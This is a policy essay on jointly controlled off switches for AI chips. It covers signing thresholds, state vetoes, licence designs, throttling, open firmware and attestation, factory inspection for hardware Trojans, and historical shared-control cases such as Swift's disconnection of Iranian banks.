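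This argument depends on which decision a state can veto. If a state can veto the continued use of the current rules, the most cautious holder has the advantage, since it can let the chips stop unless the others accept stricter rules. The advantage goes to the most risk-tolerant holder if states can veto only changes to the rules, because it can block stricter rules while others extend the lax ones. So requiring unanimity for updates while keeping extensions easy protects states from new restrictions but does little to make development depend on everyone's consent. The case for vetoes also supports requiring unanimity for extensions, which brings back the hostage problem in full. Sastry and colleagues also warn that giving many parties a veto can block desirable progress, including progress towards the goals the vetoes were meant to serve.

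Operating licences raise the same choice for individual chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that abuse could be limited by accepting a licence from any one of several major states. Only one state would have to sign (k = 1), so a chip would stop only if all of the states refused to license it. An equivalent kill command would need every state's signature. This is one version of a broader proposal to require consensus among independent jurisdictions for remote disablement, which Ansari notes researchers have not designed in detail.

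The drawback is that any one of these states can protect an offender, including itself. Aarne and Petrie want to use licences to deal with chips that a government says have gone missing, because other governments could be reassured if nobody was licensing those chips. But if one signature is enough, a government that hid the chips can license them itself. Petrie and colleagues point out that a state can prove it issued a licence by showing it, but proving it did not issue one is much harder.

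A permissive licence rule also might not keep chips running if the rule for extending rulesets were strict. Suppose a chip needs both a licence from any one of five states and a current ruleset that at least three of them have extended. Three states can then stop the chip by letting the ruleset expire, even if the other two are willing to license it. When a chip needs several kinds of approval, states can stop it by blocking whichever one is easiest to block.

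### A state that has escaped the rules

Aarne and Petrie's hardest case is a state that secretly bypasses the restrictions on its own chips and then refuses to sign for everyone else. Normally the hostage problem is limited because a state that refuses to sign loses the use of its own chips too, but a state that has bypassed the restrictions can refuse and keep its own chips running.

Suppose five states must all sign every update, there are no extensions, and one state has escaped, so its chips no longer respond to the switch. That state can go on signing until it is ready and then refuse. When the current update expires, the other four states' chips lock down while the escaped state's chips keep running, and the four can't use the switch to retaliate. They may get little warning even if each update lasts three months, because the escaped state can wait to refuse until the current update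 is about to expire. Requiring everyone to sign each new update a month early would give them more warning.

If extension needs only a majority, three of the four remaining states can keep the chips running, and the escaped state would need two allies to stop the chips. But the four are still bound by the old rules. If those rules limit the size of training runs, the escaped state can exceed the limit, and the others can't raise it without the escaped state's signature. They also can't remove that state's key, because changing the list of signers is an update and needs the same signature. Aarne and Petrie warn that this could concentrate power in the escaped state and push others into drastic, destabilising action to prevent it.

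How tempting this would be depends on how much the refusal adds to the state's lead. Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of two rivals in an AI race. It gives a value of 1 to keeping the agreement and 0 to losing the race or suffering a catastrophe. The expected value of breaking the agreement first is

(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance of winning)

They suggest 1.5 for the value of winning and 10% for the chance of catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is then worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. Suppose a state that has escaped the rules would have a 65% chance of winning while its rival's chips still worked. Breaking the agreement would have an expected value of 0.88, compared with 1 for keeping it. If the state could also shut down its rival's chips by refusing a signature, and so raise its chance of winning to 85%, the expected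 value of breaking the agreement would rise to 1.15, making it the better choice.

The model's results are sensitive to its inputs. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the 74% falls to 56%. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that the model probably overstates the agreement's stability, because it treats defeat by a rival state as no better than a catastrophe. Both points make the escaped-state case more worrying, since a smaller advantage would tempt a state.

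Lowering the threshold for updates from five to four would let the other four states respond. They could loosen their own rules to catch up, fix the flaw on chips that the escaped state had not yet compromised, and remove its key. But the escaped state could still block all of this with one ally, and any four states would have the same powers over a fifth that had done nothing wrong.

A narrower option is to use different thresholds for different updates. Four states could raise the limit on training runs up to a fixed ceiling, while all other updates would still need all five. This would help the four catch up with the fifth without letting them impose new restrictions on it. However, it would also let four states weaken the safety rules over the objections of a cautious fifth.

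The holders could also give up forced expiry and let owners decide whether to install updates. Refusing to sign an update would then not stop anyone's chips. But owners would have little reason to install anything that restricted them, so in practice the rules could only become looser. Aarne and Petrie think this could suit a system that starts with very strict rules and relaxes them as evidence of safety builds up, but it would not suit one that starts permissive and might need to become stricter.

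| Updates need | Extensions need | What one escaped state can do alone | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 | Not available | Stop the other states' chips and freeze their rules | Any holder can take the others hostage |
| All 5 | Any 3 | Freeze the rules | Three holders can secretly keep old rules in use |
| All 5 | Any 1 | Freeze the rules | One holder can secretly keep old rules in use |
| Any 4 | Any 3 | Neither | Four holders can impose rules on the fifth |
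| All 5, but installing them is voluntary | Not needed | Block any loosening of the rules | Owners can ignore stricter rules |

Extension by majority looks like the best trade-off. It prevents one state from shutting down all the others, and three states would have to collude to abuse it. Letting any four states change the rules would deal with the remaining danger, but it would remove the vetoes that Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on. If those states kept their vetoes, a state that had escaped could not switch off its rivals' chips alone, but it could use its veto to hold them to rules it no longer followed.

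## Limits on whom the switch can target

A threshold sets how many key holders must agree before chips stop, but it doesn't determine whose chips they can stop. Suppose five states share the signing power and a licence needs three signatures, so any three states can stop chips by refusing to sign. If each licence covers one device, three states can refuse to license a fourth state's data centres while still licensing their own, and they lose almost nothing by doing so. If a single licence covers every chip in the world, they can stop the fourth state's chips only by stopping their own too, at great loss to themselves.

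Petrie's security blocks need device-specific licences, because each licence is issued in response to a random number generated by one block. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who steals one key can unlock only some of them. If each batch went to a different country, the key holders could use these separate keys to target countries. Aarne and Petrie want each customer to receive a random mix of devices, so that nobody can buy up a batch they have secretly compromised. This would also spread every batch over many countries, making it harder to target one country by batch.

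Selective licences are useful against smuggling because, as Ansari notes, an authority can withhold the licence signal from chips diverted to an unauthorised country. A general licence would start the smuggled chips along with all the others. But this selectivity also lets the authority stop a rival's chips.

### Buterin's weekly signature

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a general stop meant to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He would turn to it only if making people legally liable for harm proved too weak. Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that needs signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. All three would have to sign, so any one of them could stop the hardware by withholding its signature.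 Consumer devices would be exempt.

Every chip would accept the same signatures, which would not refer to any particular device. For example, the three bodies might sign the message "week 14". Officials would make one decision a week, whereas device-specific licences could number billions a day.

Even if the signatures don't name a device, the bodies could still favour some data centres by publicly refusing to sign, then signing in private and passing the signatures to them. Buterin suggests that chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record copied across many computers. The chip would check a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Anyone could copy the published signatures, so authorising one machine would in practice authorise all of them.

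A general signature makes it harder to stop owners from saving up permission to compute. Because the same signature goes to every chip, it can't be tied to each chip's random number, so the chip would need another way to determine when the signature expires. Petrie and Aarne mention a secure clock or a counter of the chip's cycles. They warn that with a counter, an owner could secretly leave a chip idle to save up running time. If each weekly signature added a week's worth of cycles, an owner who expected a pause could leave chips idle beforehand and run them after it began. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to reduce this risk.

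Buterin's main political argument is that hardware that accepts only a general signature makes exemptions difficult, whereas a legal order to shut down could easily acquire them. Exemptions concern him because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and that governments exempt their own militaries from safety rules by default. He also prefers limits that apply to everyone over export controls, which assume that one's own side can be trusted. He returned to the idea of a switch in December 2025, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres. According to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (2025), he argued for building an emergency "pause button" instead of slowing AI immediately.

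Buterin describes the pause as a temporary stopgap, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

### Equal treatment with unequal effects

A general stop discourages abuse only if those who order it also suffer from it. International bodies own few AI chips, so the harm would fall on their member states, and unevenly. Suppose bloc A has 70 units of computing power, bloc B has 20, and a tenth of each is exempt from the scheme. A stop would cut A by 63 units, to 7, and B by 18, to 2. A would still have 3.5 times as much as B, but its lead would shrink from 50 units to 5. If B's economy also depends less on AI, and B can influence one of the three bodies, it can threaten a stop that would do it little harm.

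Aarne and Petrie see a use for this kind of leverage. One of their options for preserving the balance of power would let each bloc disable much of the others' AI computing. They don't expect blocs to use this veto regularly. It would be meant to help lagging states persuade the leaders to slow down or share technology. Whether such pressure is a safeguard or extortion depends largely on what the lagging bloc demands.

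Chips outside the scheme can turn a general stop into a targeted one. If 11 of B's 20 units were outside it, a stop would leave B ahead by 11 units to 7. Some of those chips might be older models without a switch. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in governance hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace other chips in frontier AI development, from when the manufacturer starts work on them. During those years, a state with the newest chips would lose the most from a stop, while a state limited to older chips by export controls would lose little.

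A rule that applies to everyone can still target a particular state. Buterin's signature contains no rules, but somebody has to define "industrial-scale" hardware. A definition based on the power of a single chip could exempt a country that links many weaker chips, while one based on the size of the cluster would include it. Rulesets offer more scope for this. Even if every chip had the same ruleset, the states that wrote it could slow a type of chip used mainly by another state and lose nothing themselves. Aarne and Petrie see no clear mechanism that could keep rules fully neutral.

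### Limits built into the chips

The FlexHEG reports describe several limits that designers could build into the chips to restrain whoever controls them.

| Limit | Abuse it prevents | Legitimate action it also prevents | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline ruleset: small clusters may always compute | Cutting off small users completely | Stopping a dangerous computation that fits on a small cluster | High, because nobody can force owners to install corrections |
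| Irrevocably approved workloads | Shutting down approved services that people rely on | Withdrawing a model that later proves dangerous | Chips must recognise the exact workload, and states must agree who approves it |
| Rules that may only loosen | Adding abusive restrictions later | Tightening rules after new evidence of danger | Low, if owners may decline updates |
| Rules about future rules | Writing later rules against one state | Adopting a justified rule that the designers ruled out | High, because fairness is hard to define technically |
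| Region locks with anonymous checks | Singling out one device in a permitted region | Stopping one offender in that region | Measuring rough location is feasible, but protecting anonymity is harder |

A chip would fall back on the baseline ruleset when its licence or normal ruleset expired. It would have to confirm that it was in a small cluster with a slow outside connection, so that an owner could not join many small clusters into a large one. Aarne and Petrie would set the permitted size near the amount of computing that criminals could get from consumer chips anyway. They also describe a fallback that only slows the chip. They point out that a generous minimum would weaken the switch, while a very low one would hardly differ from having no minimum.

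This guarantee could make states more willing to be outvoted, since they would keep many everyday uses of AI whatever the others decided. But Aarne and Petrie expect major states to reject any arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely. They also think a baseline ruleset would be too difficult for early versions of the technology.

Approved workloads could protect computing on a larger scale. An authority might sign approval for a particular model with particular safeguards, or for a commonly used scientific simulation. Petrie and colleagues suggest that if the most popular models had such approval, most chips that run finished AI systems could work without a licence. Owners would apply for one only to develop new systems. However, a state that could approve its own workloads could undermine the international rules, so approvals would need shared control too.

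Rules that can only be loosened would protect owners from a later demand that their chips contact an authority before working. They would also prevent states from introducing operating licences after an emergency. Aarne and Petrie suggest a partial way around this, in which chips used for research could block the transfer of advanced models to any chip that hasn't installed a later update. Owners could still decline the update, but they wouldn't get the new models. States would regain some power to tighten the rules and to coerce.

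One way to limit future rules is to have the chip reject any ruleset that names a country, but a ruleset could target one country's chips without naming it. Numerical limits are easier to check. For example, the chip could reject any update that set the maximum size of a training run below a fixed floor. According to Petrie and Aarne, commitments like this require a part of the chip's logic that nobody can change. The states therefore could not lower the floor on existing chips if it later turned out to be dangerously high.

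Region locks rely on the time a signal takes to travel. A chip contacts a trusted server, called a landmark, and locks down unless the reply arrives quickly enough. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the landmark is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

Aarne and Petrie argue that the landmarks' owner could decide where chips work without discriminating between devices. That protects individual users but still lets the owner target a country by closing the landmarks there. The protection for individuals also depends on anonymity, because a landmark can disable a chip that identifies itself by ignoring its messages. Petrie and colleagues suggest anonymous messages, but acknowledge that the authority could refuse to answer chips that don't identify themselves.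 They also suggest that chips accept landmarks run by several states, so that no single state could disable them this way.

### Slowing chips instead of stopping them

Designers could also limit how much harm a switch does. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) propose slowing AI workloads by restricting a chip's memory system. They simulated an Nvidia A100 chip running language models. These models first process the user's prompt and then generate an answer piece by piece, and the two stages respond differently to each restriction. The table shows the loss of speed when the chip has one-eighth of the usual amount of a resource, or eight times the usual delay. The cache is a fast on-chip store for recently used data.

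| What the chip restricts | Loss of speed, processing the prompt | Loss of speed, generating the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% |
| Cache response time | 3% | 80% |
| Cache data rate | 66% | 19% |
| Access to the cores' shared memory | 63% | 17% |

Each mechanism would need at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage elements, a negligible addition to such a chip. In tests on six other kinds of work, including scientific computing and graphics, the restrictions generally caused much smaller slowdowns than they did for AI, except in a scientific program that also relied heavily on shared memory. Turning off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything. Unlike a full stop or a cut in cores, throttling could therefore restrain AI while sparing much of the other work in a data centre.

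The simulations tested only the running of finished models, so they don't show how well the method would slow training. An 80% loss of speed falls short of Buterin's 90% target, and an owner with five times as many chips could make up for it. Some combinations of restrictions slow the chip more than expected from their separate effects.

Throttling can also affect companies unequally. A longer cache delay would badly hurt a company whose models write long answers, but hardly affect one whose models mostly read documents. States could therefore choose the setting that most hurts a rival's industry. A mild penalty is also easier to use. A government that would never shut down another country's data centres over a trade dispute might be willing to slow them by 20%.

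Ma and colleagues leave open who should control the throttle. They require only that an outside command come from a trusted authority and that the chip verify it cryptographically. An unwilling owner could block that command, so the chip would have to run slowly by default and need a licence to run faster. The chip could also detect dangerous behaviour itself, without any outside authority, but that depends on advances in understanding what happens inside AI models.

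### Governments and their own users

Splitting a key among governments doesn't limit a government that has a separate key for its own citizens' chips. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that need a device-specific licence from the government of the country where they are meant to operate. Such licences could help prevent smuggling and malicious use, but the government could also refuse one to a newspaper, a university or an opposition party without breaking any international rule. Other states would have no vote, because the decision wouldn't use the shared key.

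Refusing a licence is quicker and less visible than a police raid on a data centre, since officials can stop thousands of devices at once and describe the refusal as an administrative matter. If chips accepted a licence from any of several major states, users could get one from a foreign government, but their own government could make that a crime. Aarne and Petrie also suggest protections in national laws or constitutions, but these depend on courts that can enforce them. A country could split its domestic key between a regulator and a court, though this would help only if the court were independent.

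Aarne and Petrie observe that if a country's armed forces consist largely of AI systems, whoever controls those systems controls the country in practice. They suggest that hardware guarantees could help keep such forces under democratic, civilian control. For that purpose, sharing keys among a country's own institutions would matter more than sharing them with other states.

Measures that make chips easier to track could weaken users' protection. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that new chips should work only if they securely prove their location. It also recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing from cloud providers, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres. A baseline ruleset protects people who own a small cluster, but it would not protect customers who rent. Their government could cut them off without using the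 switch by ordering the provider to close their accounts.

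## What open firmware lets outsiders check

A limit that is supposed to be built into a chip, such as a guaranteed minimum of computing, protects the owner only if it is actually there. Shared keys also don't protect against a second key or kill command that the manufacturer has hidden in the chip. Publishing the firmware is meant to rule this out by letting outsiders list every key and command that the chip accepts.

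They can rely on that list only if three separate claims are true.

| Claim | What supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The published code is sound | Expert review, testing and formal proof | A weakness in the specification that the code follows |
| The chip runs that code | Reproducible builds and attestation | A false report from an altered or fake chip |
| The silicon matches the published design | Physical inspection | A change too small to see, or one on a chip that nobody inspected |

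### Whether the code is sound

Reviewers can read published code for mistakes and run tests on it. A formal proof shows mathematically that the code has a stated property for every input, such as never loading firmware without a valid signature. But a proof covers only the properties somebody thought to state. If the specification contains a weakness, code can follow it perfectly and still be unsafe.

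Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a US encryption standard, is the best-known suspected case of a weakness hidden in a published design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency put the weakness there deliberately. The standard published two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step the generator has a secret number r, and it takes its output from r·Q and its next secret state from r·P. Computing r·P from r·Q is normally infeasible. But if whoever chose the points knew a number d for which P = d·Q, they could multiply r·Q by d to get r·P, and then predict all later output. Nobody without d could exploit this weakness, even though the standard was public.

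A predictable random number generator would expose an off switch's secret key. In the Schnorr signature, z = r + c × s, anyone who can predict the one-time number r can work out the secret key s from a single signature. FROST reduces this risk by mixing each holder's key share into its one-time numbers.

To guard against hidden weaknesses, Aarne and Petrie propose that designers justify every choice to partners who distrust them. Those partners would then object to two unexplained points on a curve, for example. Aarne and Petrie expect such weaknesses to be even harder to spot in a chip's physical defences, because that field is less well established than cryptography.

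### Whether the chip runs it

Programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into the binary that a chip runs. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same binary. Without reproducible builds, reviewers may approve source code that is very different from the code used to make the chip's binary.

A British evaluation centre held the source code of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and tested its products. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) says Huawei controlled its build process so poorly that the centre could not routinely confirm that British networks used the same products it tested. ITPro's *UK gov* reported that British officials wanted repeatable builds for every Huawei product deployed in the country. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021), which supervised the centre, noted progress during 2020 on matching binaries to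 source code, but no overall improvement in the quality of the software.

A reproducible build tells outsiders what the right binary looks like. To find out whether a particular chip is running it, they need attestation, a report that identifies the code a chip has loaded and carries a signature from a key unique to that chip. Caliptra, an open security block that companies can build into data-centre chips, does this roughly as follows, according to its specification from the CHIPS Alliance (2024):

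1. As the chip starts, permanent code inside it calculates a hash of the firmware before running it.
2. An outside verifier sends the chip a nonce.
3. The chip returns the nonce and the hashes under its signature.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved firmware.

Caliptra also records firmware updates made while the chip is running. If a chip starts with version A, changes to a flawed version B and then to C, a report on the current firmware would show only C. Caliptra therefore keeps a cumulative hash, which combines each new version with the previous result, so the sequence A, B, C gives a different value from A, C. Version B cannot erase the evidence that it ran. The record resets after a cold restart, so a verifier that checks too rarely could still miss a brief firmware change.

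The verifier also has to know that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. Normally the manufacturer issues a certificate for the key, but a dishonest manufacturer could certify a key on an ordinary computer that imitates a chip. Caliptra lets the owner issue certificates too, which helps an owner who distrusts the manufacturer but not a foreign state that distrusts the owner. If someone altered the hardware that calculates the hashes, the chip could report the approved firmware while running something else.

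### Whether the silicon matches the design

Most companies that design chips send their design files to another company's factory, where someone could alter the circuit before production. Engineers call such a change a hardware Trojan. Puschner, Moos and colleagues give a kill switch as an example of what a Trojan might contain in *A Real-World Hardware Trojan Detection Case Study*.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test of whether inspection could find changes to a chip. Moos, one of the researchers, had designed several chips and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and the design files. They could not alter the finished chips, so Moos made small changes to the files instead. The other researchers then stripped the chips down, took several thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers and used software to look for differences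 between the images and the files.

The method found 37 of the 40 changes, but it also flagged about 500 unaltered cells (the small building blocks of a circuit) out of more than 1.5 million. All three missed changes were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the finest features and where a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. Today's AI chips have much finer features, so the result is encouraging for a simple security processor made with older technology but much less so for the AI chip itself.

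Petrie and Aarne note that putting the security processor on the main AI chip makes it harder for the owner to tamper with. But the processor would then have the same tiny features as the rest of the chip, which would make it harder for outsiders to inspect.

Inspection also tends to destroy the chip. A gentler method, which Andrew "bunnie" Huang (2023) calls IRIS, shines infrared light through the back of a chip and photographs the circuits with a modified digital camera. The images are too coarse to show individual logic cells, but they can rule out large areas of extra circuitry. The chip's self-tests can check the finer details. IRIS requires the back of the silicon to be exposed, so manufacturers have to "design for inspectability", as Huang writes in his 38C3 slides. FlexHEG's tamper-protected enclosure would probably block the view, in which case inspectors would need to photograph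 the chip before the enclosure is sealed.

Opening up the security processor also leaves the rest of the AI chip closed. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia AI chip contains 10 to 40 small processors, some of which run a system with access to everything on the chip. A manufacturer could hide a kill switch in one of these processors even if the security processor had no hidden functions. Manufacturers already have this power, and publishing FlexHEG's firmware would not remove it.

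### Watching the factory

Since nobody can inspect every chip this closely, Aarne and Petrie also want to oversee production. Factory machines could be locked to the approved design, and making anything else would require permission from an international representative. Randomly chosen facilities not run by the manufacturer would test the finished processors. Intelligence agencies would be invited to try to corrupt the process and rewarded if they succeeded.

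Aarne and Petrie would publish these procedures. They argue that publication would do little to help the most important attackers, the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway.

As a last check, inspectors would extensively test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000. If an attacker slips n altered devices into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 63% for 1,000 altered devices. Aarne and Petrie's footnote mistakenly describes this formula as the chance that none is sampled, which is about 37%, but they use the 63% correctly.

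They also suggest saving money by imaging only some of the sampled chips. The right-hand column below shows the effect of inspectors imaging one sampled chip in ten.

| Altered devices | Chance that at least one is sampled | Chance that at least one is imaged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

Ordinary tests might reveal some alterations, but probably not a well-hidden switch that responds only to a secret message, so the right-hand column is the better guide to that danger. Even these figures hold only if inspectors recognise the alteration when they see it.

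Sampling works best against attacks that need many chips. A state that wanted to shut down a rival's AI industry would have to alter thousands of devices, so inspectors would have a good chance of finding one. But Aarne and Petrie point out that stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device, which sampling would almost certainly miss. Inspectors would need to sample about 3% of production to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of 100 altered devices. If production is a million devices, that means sampling 30,000 instead of 1,000.

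Aarne and Petrie think that even if all these measures were implemented imperfectly, corrupting production would be harder than some other form of attack. This is plausible if the safeguards are independent, but much less plausible if one state can pressure the factory, the testing facilities and the people who choose the samples.

### Designs for states that distrust each other

States could start by reviewing an existing security chip. Aarne and Petrie prefer open designs, because commercial ones often face weaker attackers and tight release schedules. However, they expect that very suspicious states might accept only a new design that those states had helped make. Working on the design together would make hidden weaknesses harder to introduce, but it would take time, so states would probably need an interim standard based on existing technology.

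If states can't work together that closely, two rival blocs could each make a security processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both, and would lock down if their outputs differed. If bloc A's processor accepted licences signed with a hidden key, bloc B's processor would reject them, so the key would be useless. Other countries could also trust the device, as long as they believed that the two blocs weren't colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the extra hardware might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the cost of the device. The part that compares the outputs would need protection too, perhaps from several nested enclosures made by different blocs.

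Under this arrangement, neither bloc can secretly permit a computation, but either can secretly prevent one. Bloc A could build its processor to disagree on command, which would lock the device. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that using several processors may increase the risk of sabotage by a single compromised one. They also describe a version in which three processors decide by majority, so two would have to disagree to stop the chip. The third processor would have to come from a manufacturer that neither bloc controlled.

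Each bloc could also make the protective enclosures for the other's chips. Bloc A wants bloc B to obey the rules, so it has a strong incentive to make enclosures that B cannot open. A might also build in a secret way to open them, but this would be of little use unless A's agents could get near B's chips.

Aarne and Petrie think this would probably not work for the security processor. If bloc A made the processors in B's chips, it could put a deliberate flaw in the part that checks operating licences. Because the processor has to respond to messages from outside, A might be able to exploit the flaw remotely to restrict B's chips. FlexHEG's stronger enclosure raises a similar concern because it would permanently disable a chip when it detected an attack. If A had designed the enclosure to react to a secret trigger as well, A could use it as an off switch. An enclosure that only shows signs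 of tampering could not stop a chip.

### What each state can check for itself

Almost any state with good programmers can review published code, build the firmware and compare the result with a chip's attestation. Physical inspection is much harder. The Bochum project brought together German and Belgian researchers and Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, which suggests that a wealthy country of moderate size could examine a few chips. Examining a thousand complex ones would take far more work.

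Even the biggest buyers of chips need help verifying that their hardware is authentic. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, January 2026) includes a talk on this by Google and Microsoft engineers. One of the talk's conclusions was that cloud companies "can't do it alone".

A state with a laboratory would also need the chip's physical layout, which determines where each component goes, to compare with its images of the chip. Caliptra publishes its logical design, which specifies what the circuit does, but the chip company that turns this design into a layout may keep the layout secret. Even with the layout, inspectors would need evidence that it faithfully implements the published logic.

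States without laboratories have to trust someone else's. They could reduce the risk by choosing their own samples at random and sending some to a laboratory in each of two rival blocs. If either laboratory reported a hidden switch, they would have a reason to investigate. They would still rely on the blocs not to collude and on both laboratories having the skill to find a hidden switch.

### Open security chips in 2026

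OpenTitan is one of two projects that show how far open security hardware has come. It is a small chip that checks whether a device is starting with authorised firmware. Google developed it with partners, and the Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes it. The developers run more than 40,000 tests on the design every night. In March, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that the chip had begun shipping in Chromebooks. Google expected to deploy it in its data centres later in the year and had started work on a second generation.

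Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, has also tested the finished silicon. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how engineers exposed the chip and tried to extract keys or disrupt its calculations with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. These tests assess how well the chip resists attack, not whether the factory followed the published design.

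Caliptra is closer to what an AI chip would need, because companies can build it into their own processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. According to *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), outside firms carry out formal verification and the project publishes its test results with each release. Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. By August 2026 developers were working on version 2.2. The programme for an October conference, published by the CHIPS Alliance (2026), included a proposal to list each firmware component in a permanent public log, so that verifiers could match a chip's report to a published build.

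Both projects supply parts that a jointly controlled switch could use, and Aarne and Petrie name them as possible building blocks. Neither solves the problem of checking silicon at scale. Caliptra's specification treats as out of scope both attacks that open up the chip and security in the factory, where its secrets and keys are installed.

### Open code and private keys

Even if all three claims are true, they establish only what a chip will do, not who should control it. The published firmware could openly require a licence from one particular government for the chip to keep running. Reviewers might find no errors, attestation might confirm that every chip runs the code, and inspectors might find no extra circuits, but that government could still stop every chip. Because the firmware is open, buyers could at least see this before they bought, though a buyer with no other supplier might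 have to accept it.

The same open hardware can support different distributions of power. OpenTitan's ownership transfer feature, Google says, puts the owner "in full control" of when to update the firmware. This suits a company that doesn't want to depend on its supplier. An off switch needs keys that the owner can't replace, because otherwise the owner could remove the switch. Caliptra checks signatures from both the manufacturer and the owner, and the factory permanently stores hashes of the keys for Caliptra's firmware in the chip. Anyone can read the code that checks those signatures, but they can't sign firmware without the keys.

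Open firmware also doesn't give outsiders a vote on what the code should be. Anyone may contribute to Caliptra and attend its meetings, but its four founding companies, all American, decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to the CHIPS Alliance's slides *Caliptra* (2025). Any three of them can therefore adopt a change, and any two can block one. A foreign government that dislikes their decision can modify a copy of the code, but existing chips will reject that version unless someone with the right keys signs it.

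## What happened where control was formally shared

Voting rules and published code show who is supposed to control a system, but not what happens when a powerful state wants something else. No jointly controlled off switch is known to be in use on AI chips, so the nearest evidence comes from older systems in which several parties formally share control.

| System | Who formally controls it | Who hosts or supplies it | When events tested it |
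|---|---|---|---|
| Swift, which carries payment messages between banks | Its member banks, through an elected board | Belgium, with a second data centre in the United States in 2001 | 2001, 2012, 2018 |
| The root key, which secures the internet's domain names | ICANN, a US non-profit, with key holders from several countries | ICANN's affiliate, at two sites in the United States | 2020, 2022 |
| US nuclear weapons stationed with NATO allies | The United States and the host country | The United States supplies the weapons, the ally the bases | 1962, 2016 |
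| The F-35 fighter | Each country that owns the aircraft | A US-led programme supplies parts, software and data | 2019, 2025 |

All four cases are well known partly because governments have quarrelled over them. They can show how shared control holds or fails, but not how often each happens.

### Swift and the Iranian banks

Banks use Swift's messages to arrange international payments. Swift describes itself as a cooperative under Belgian law, with about 2,400 shareholders who elect a board of 25 directors. According to *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Farrell and Newman, European and American banks created Swift in the 1970s because they feared having to rely on a system owned by a single New York bank. The banks put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London.

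Swift's success created a new dependence, because each bank that joined made the network more useful to the others and harder to leave. It now connects more than 11,000 institutions. Farrell and Newman argue that a state with legal power over such a hub can exploit it by collecting the information that passes through (the "panopticon effect") or by cutting off a rival (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, the state also needs suitable domestic laws and agencies. If several states have power over the hub, they may have to act together.

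The United States used the panopticon effect first. In 1992 an intergovernmental anti-money-laundering body asked Swift for its records. Swift refused and resisted government pressure for most of the decade. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could compel Swift to hand over data by subpoena. The demand was especially hard to resist because Swift kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia. For years Swift secretly supplied data for tracking terrorists' money. The member banks' votes as shareholders could not prevent this, because shareholders can't overrule a subpoena.

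The chokepoint effect followed in 2012, when the United States and the EU both wanted to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In February a US Senate committee approved language that would have allowed sanctions on Swift itself. On 15 March the EU's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) banned the supply of financial messaging services to listed Iranian entities. Swift (2012) announced the same day that it had to comply, and called the disconnection "an extraordinary and unprecedented step". It cut off some 30 banks two days later, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). Many returned in January 2016, after the nuclear deal led the EU to delist them.

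The two powers disagreed in 2018, when the United States left the nuclear deal and told Swift that it could face sanctions if it kept serving the Iranian banks. The EU tried to use a law that blocks foreign sanctions to forbid Swift from complying, as Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018) reported. Swift suspended some of the banks anyway. It says it acted to protect the stability of the global financial system, and doesn't mention the American threat.

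Farrell and Newman treat the suspension as a response to that threat, and the rest of Swift's record supports them. Swift lists disconnections in 2012, 2022 and 2025 that EU law required, the later ones aimed mainly at Russian banks. It acted without an EU order only in 2018, when it did what Washington wanted and Brussels opposed. The 2018 suspension also weakens Farrell and Newman's suggestion that, because Swift is based in Europe, the United States might have struggled in 2012 to act alone against united European opposition.

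Swift has not given in to every demand. Western politicians threatened to cut off Russia during the 2014 Ukraine crisis, but Swift did not disconnect any Russian banks over sanctions until an EU regulation required it to in 2022. Russia's central bank belonged to a forum that discusses the oversight of Swift, which gave it information but no veto.

A split signing key would have closed one of the routes governments used. Swift's staff could disconnect a bank by themselves, so a government only had to pressure one company. If five states each keep a key share on their own territory, no court can order a single office to produce three signatures. But if every licence passed through one firm's servers, that firm's government could order it to stop delivering them, and the chips would stop even though all five states had signed. Chips would need several independent ways to receive licences.

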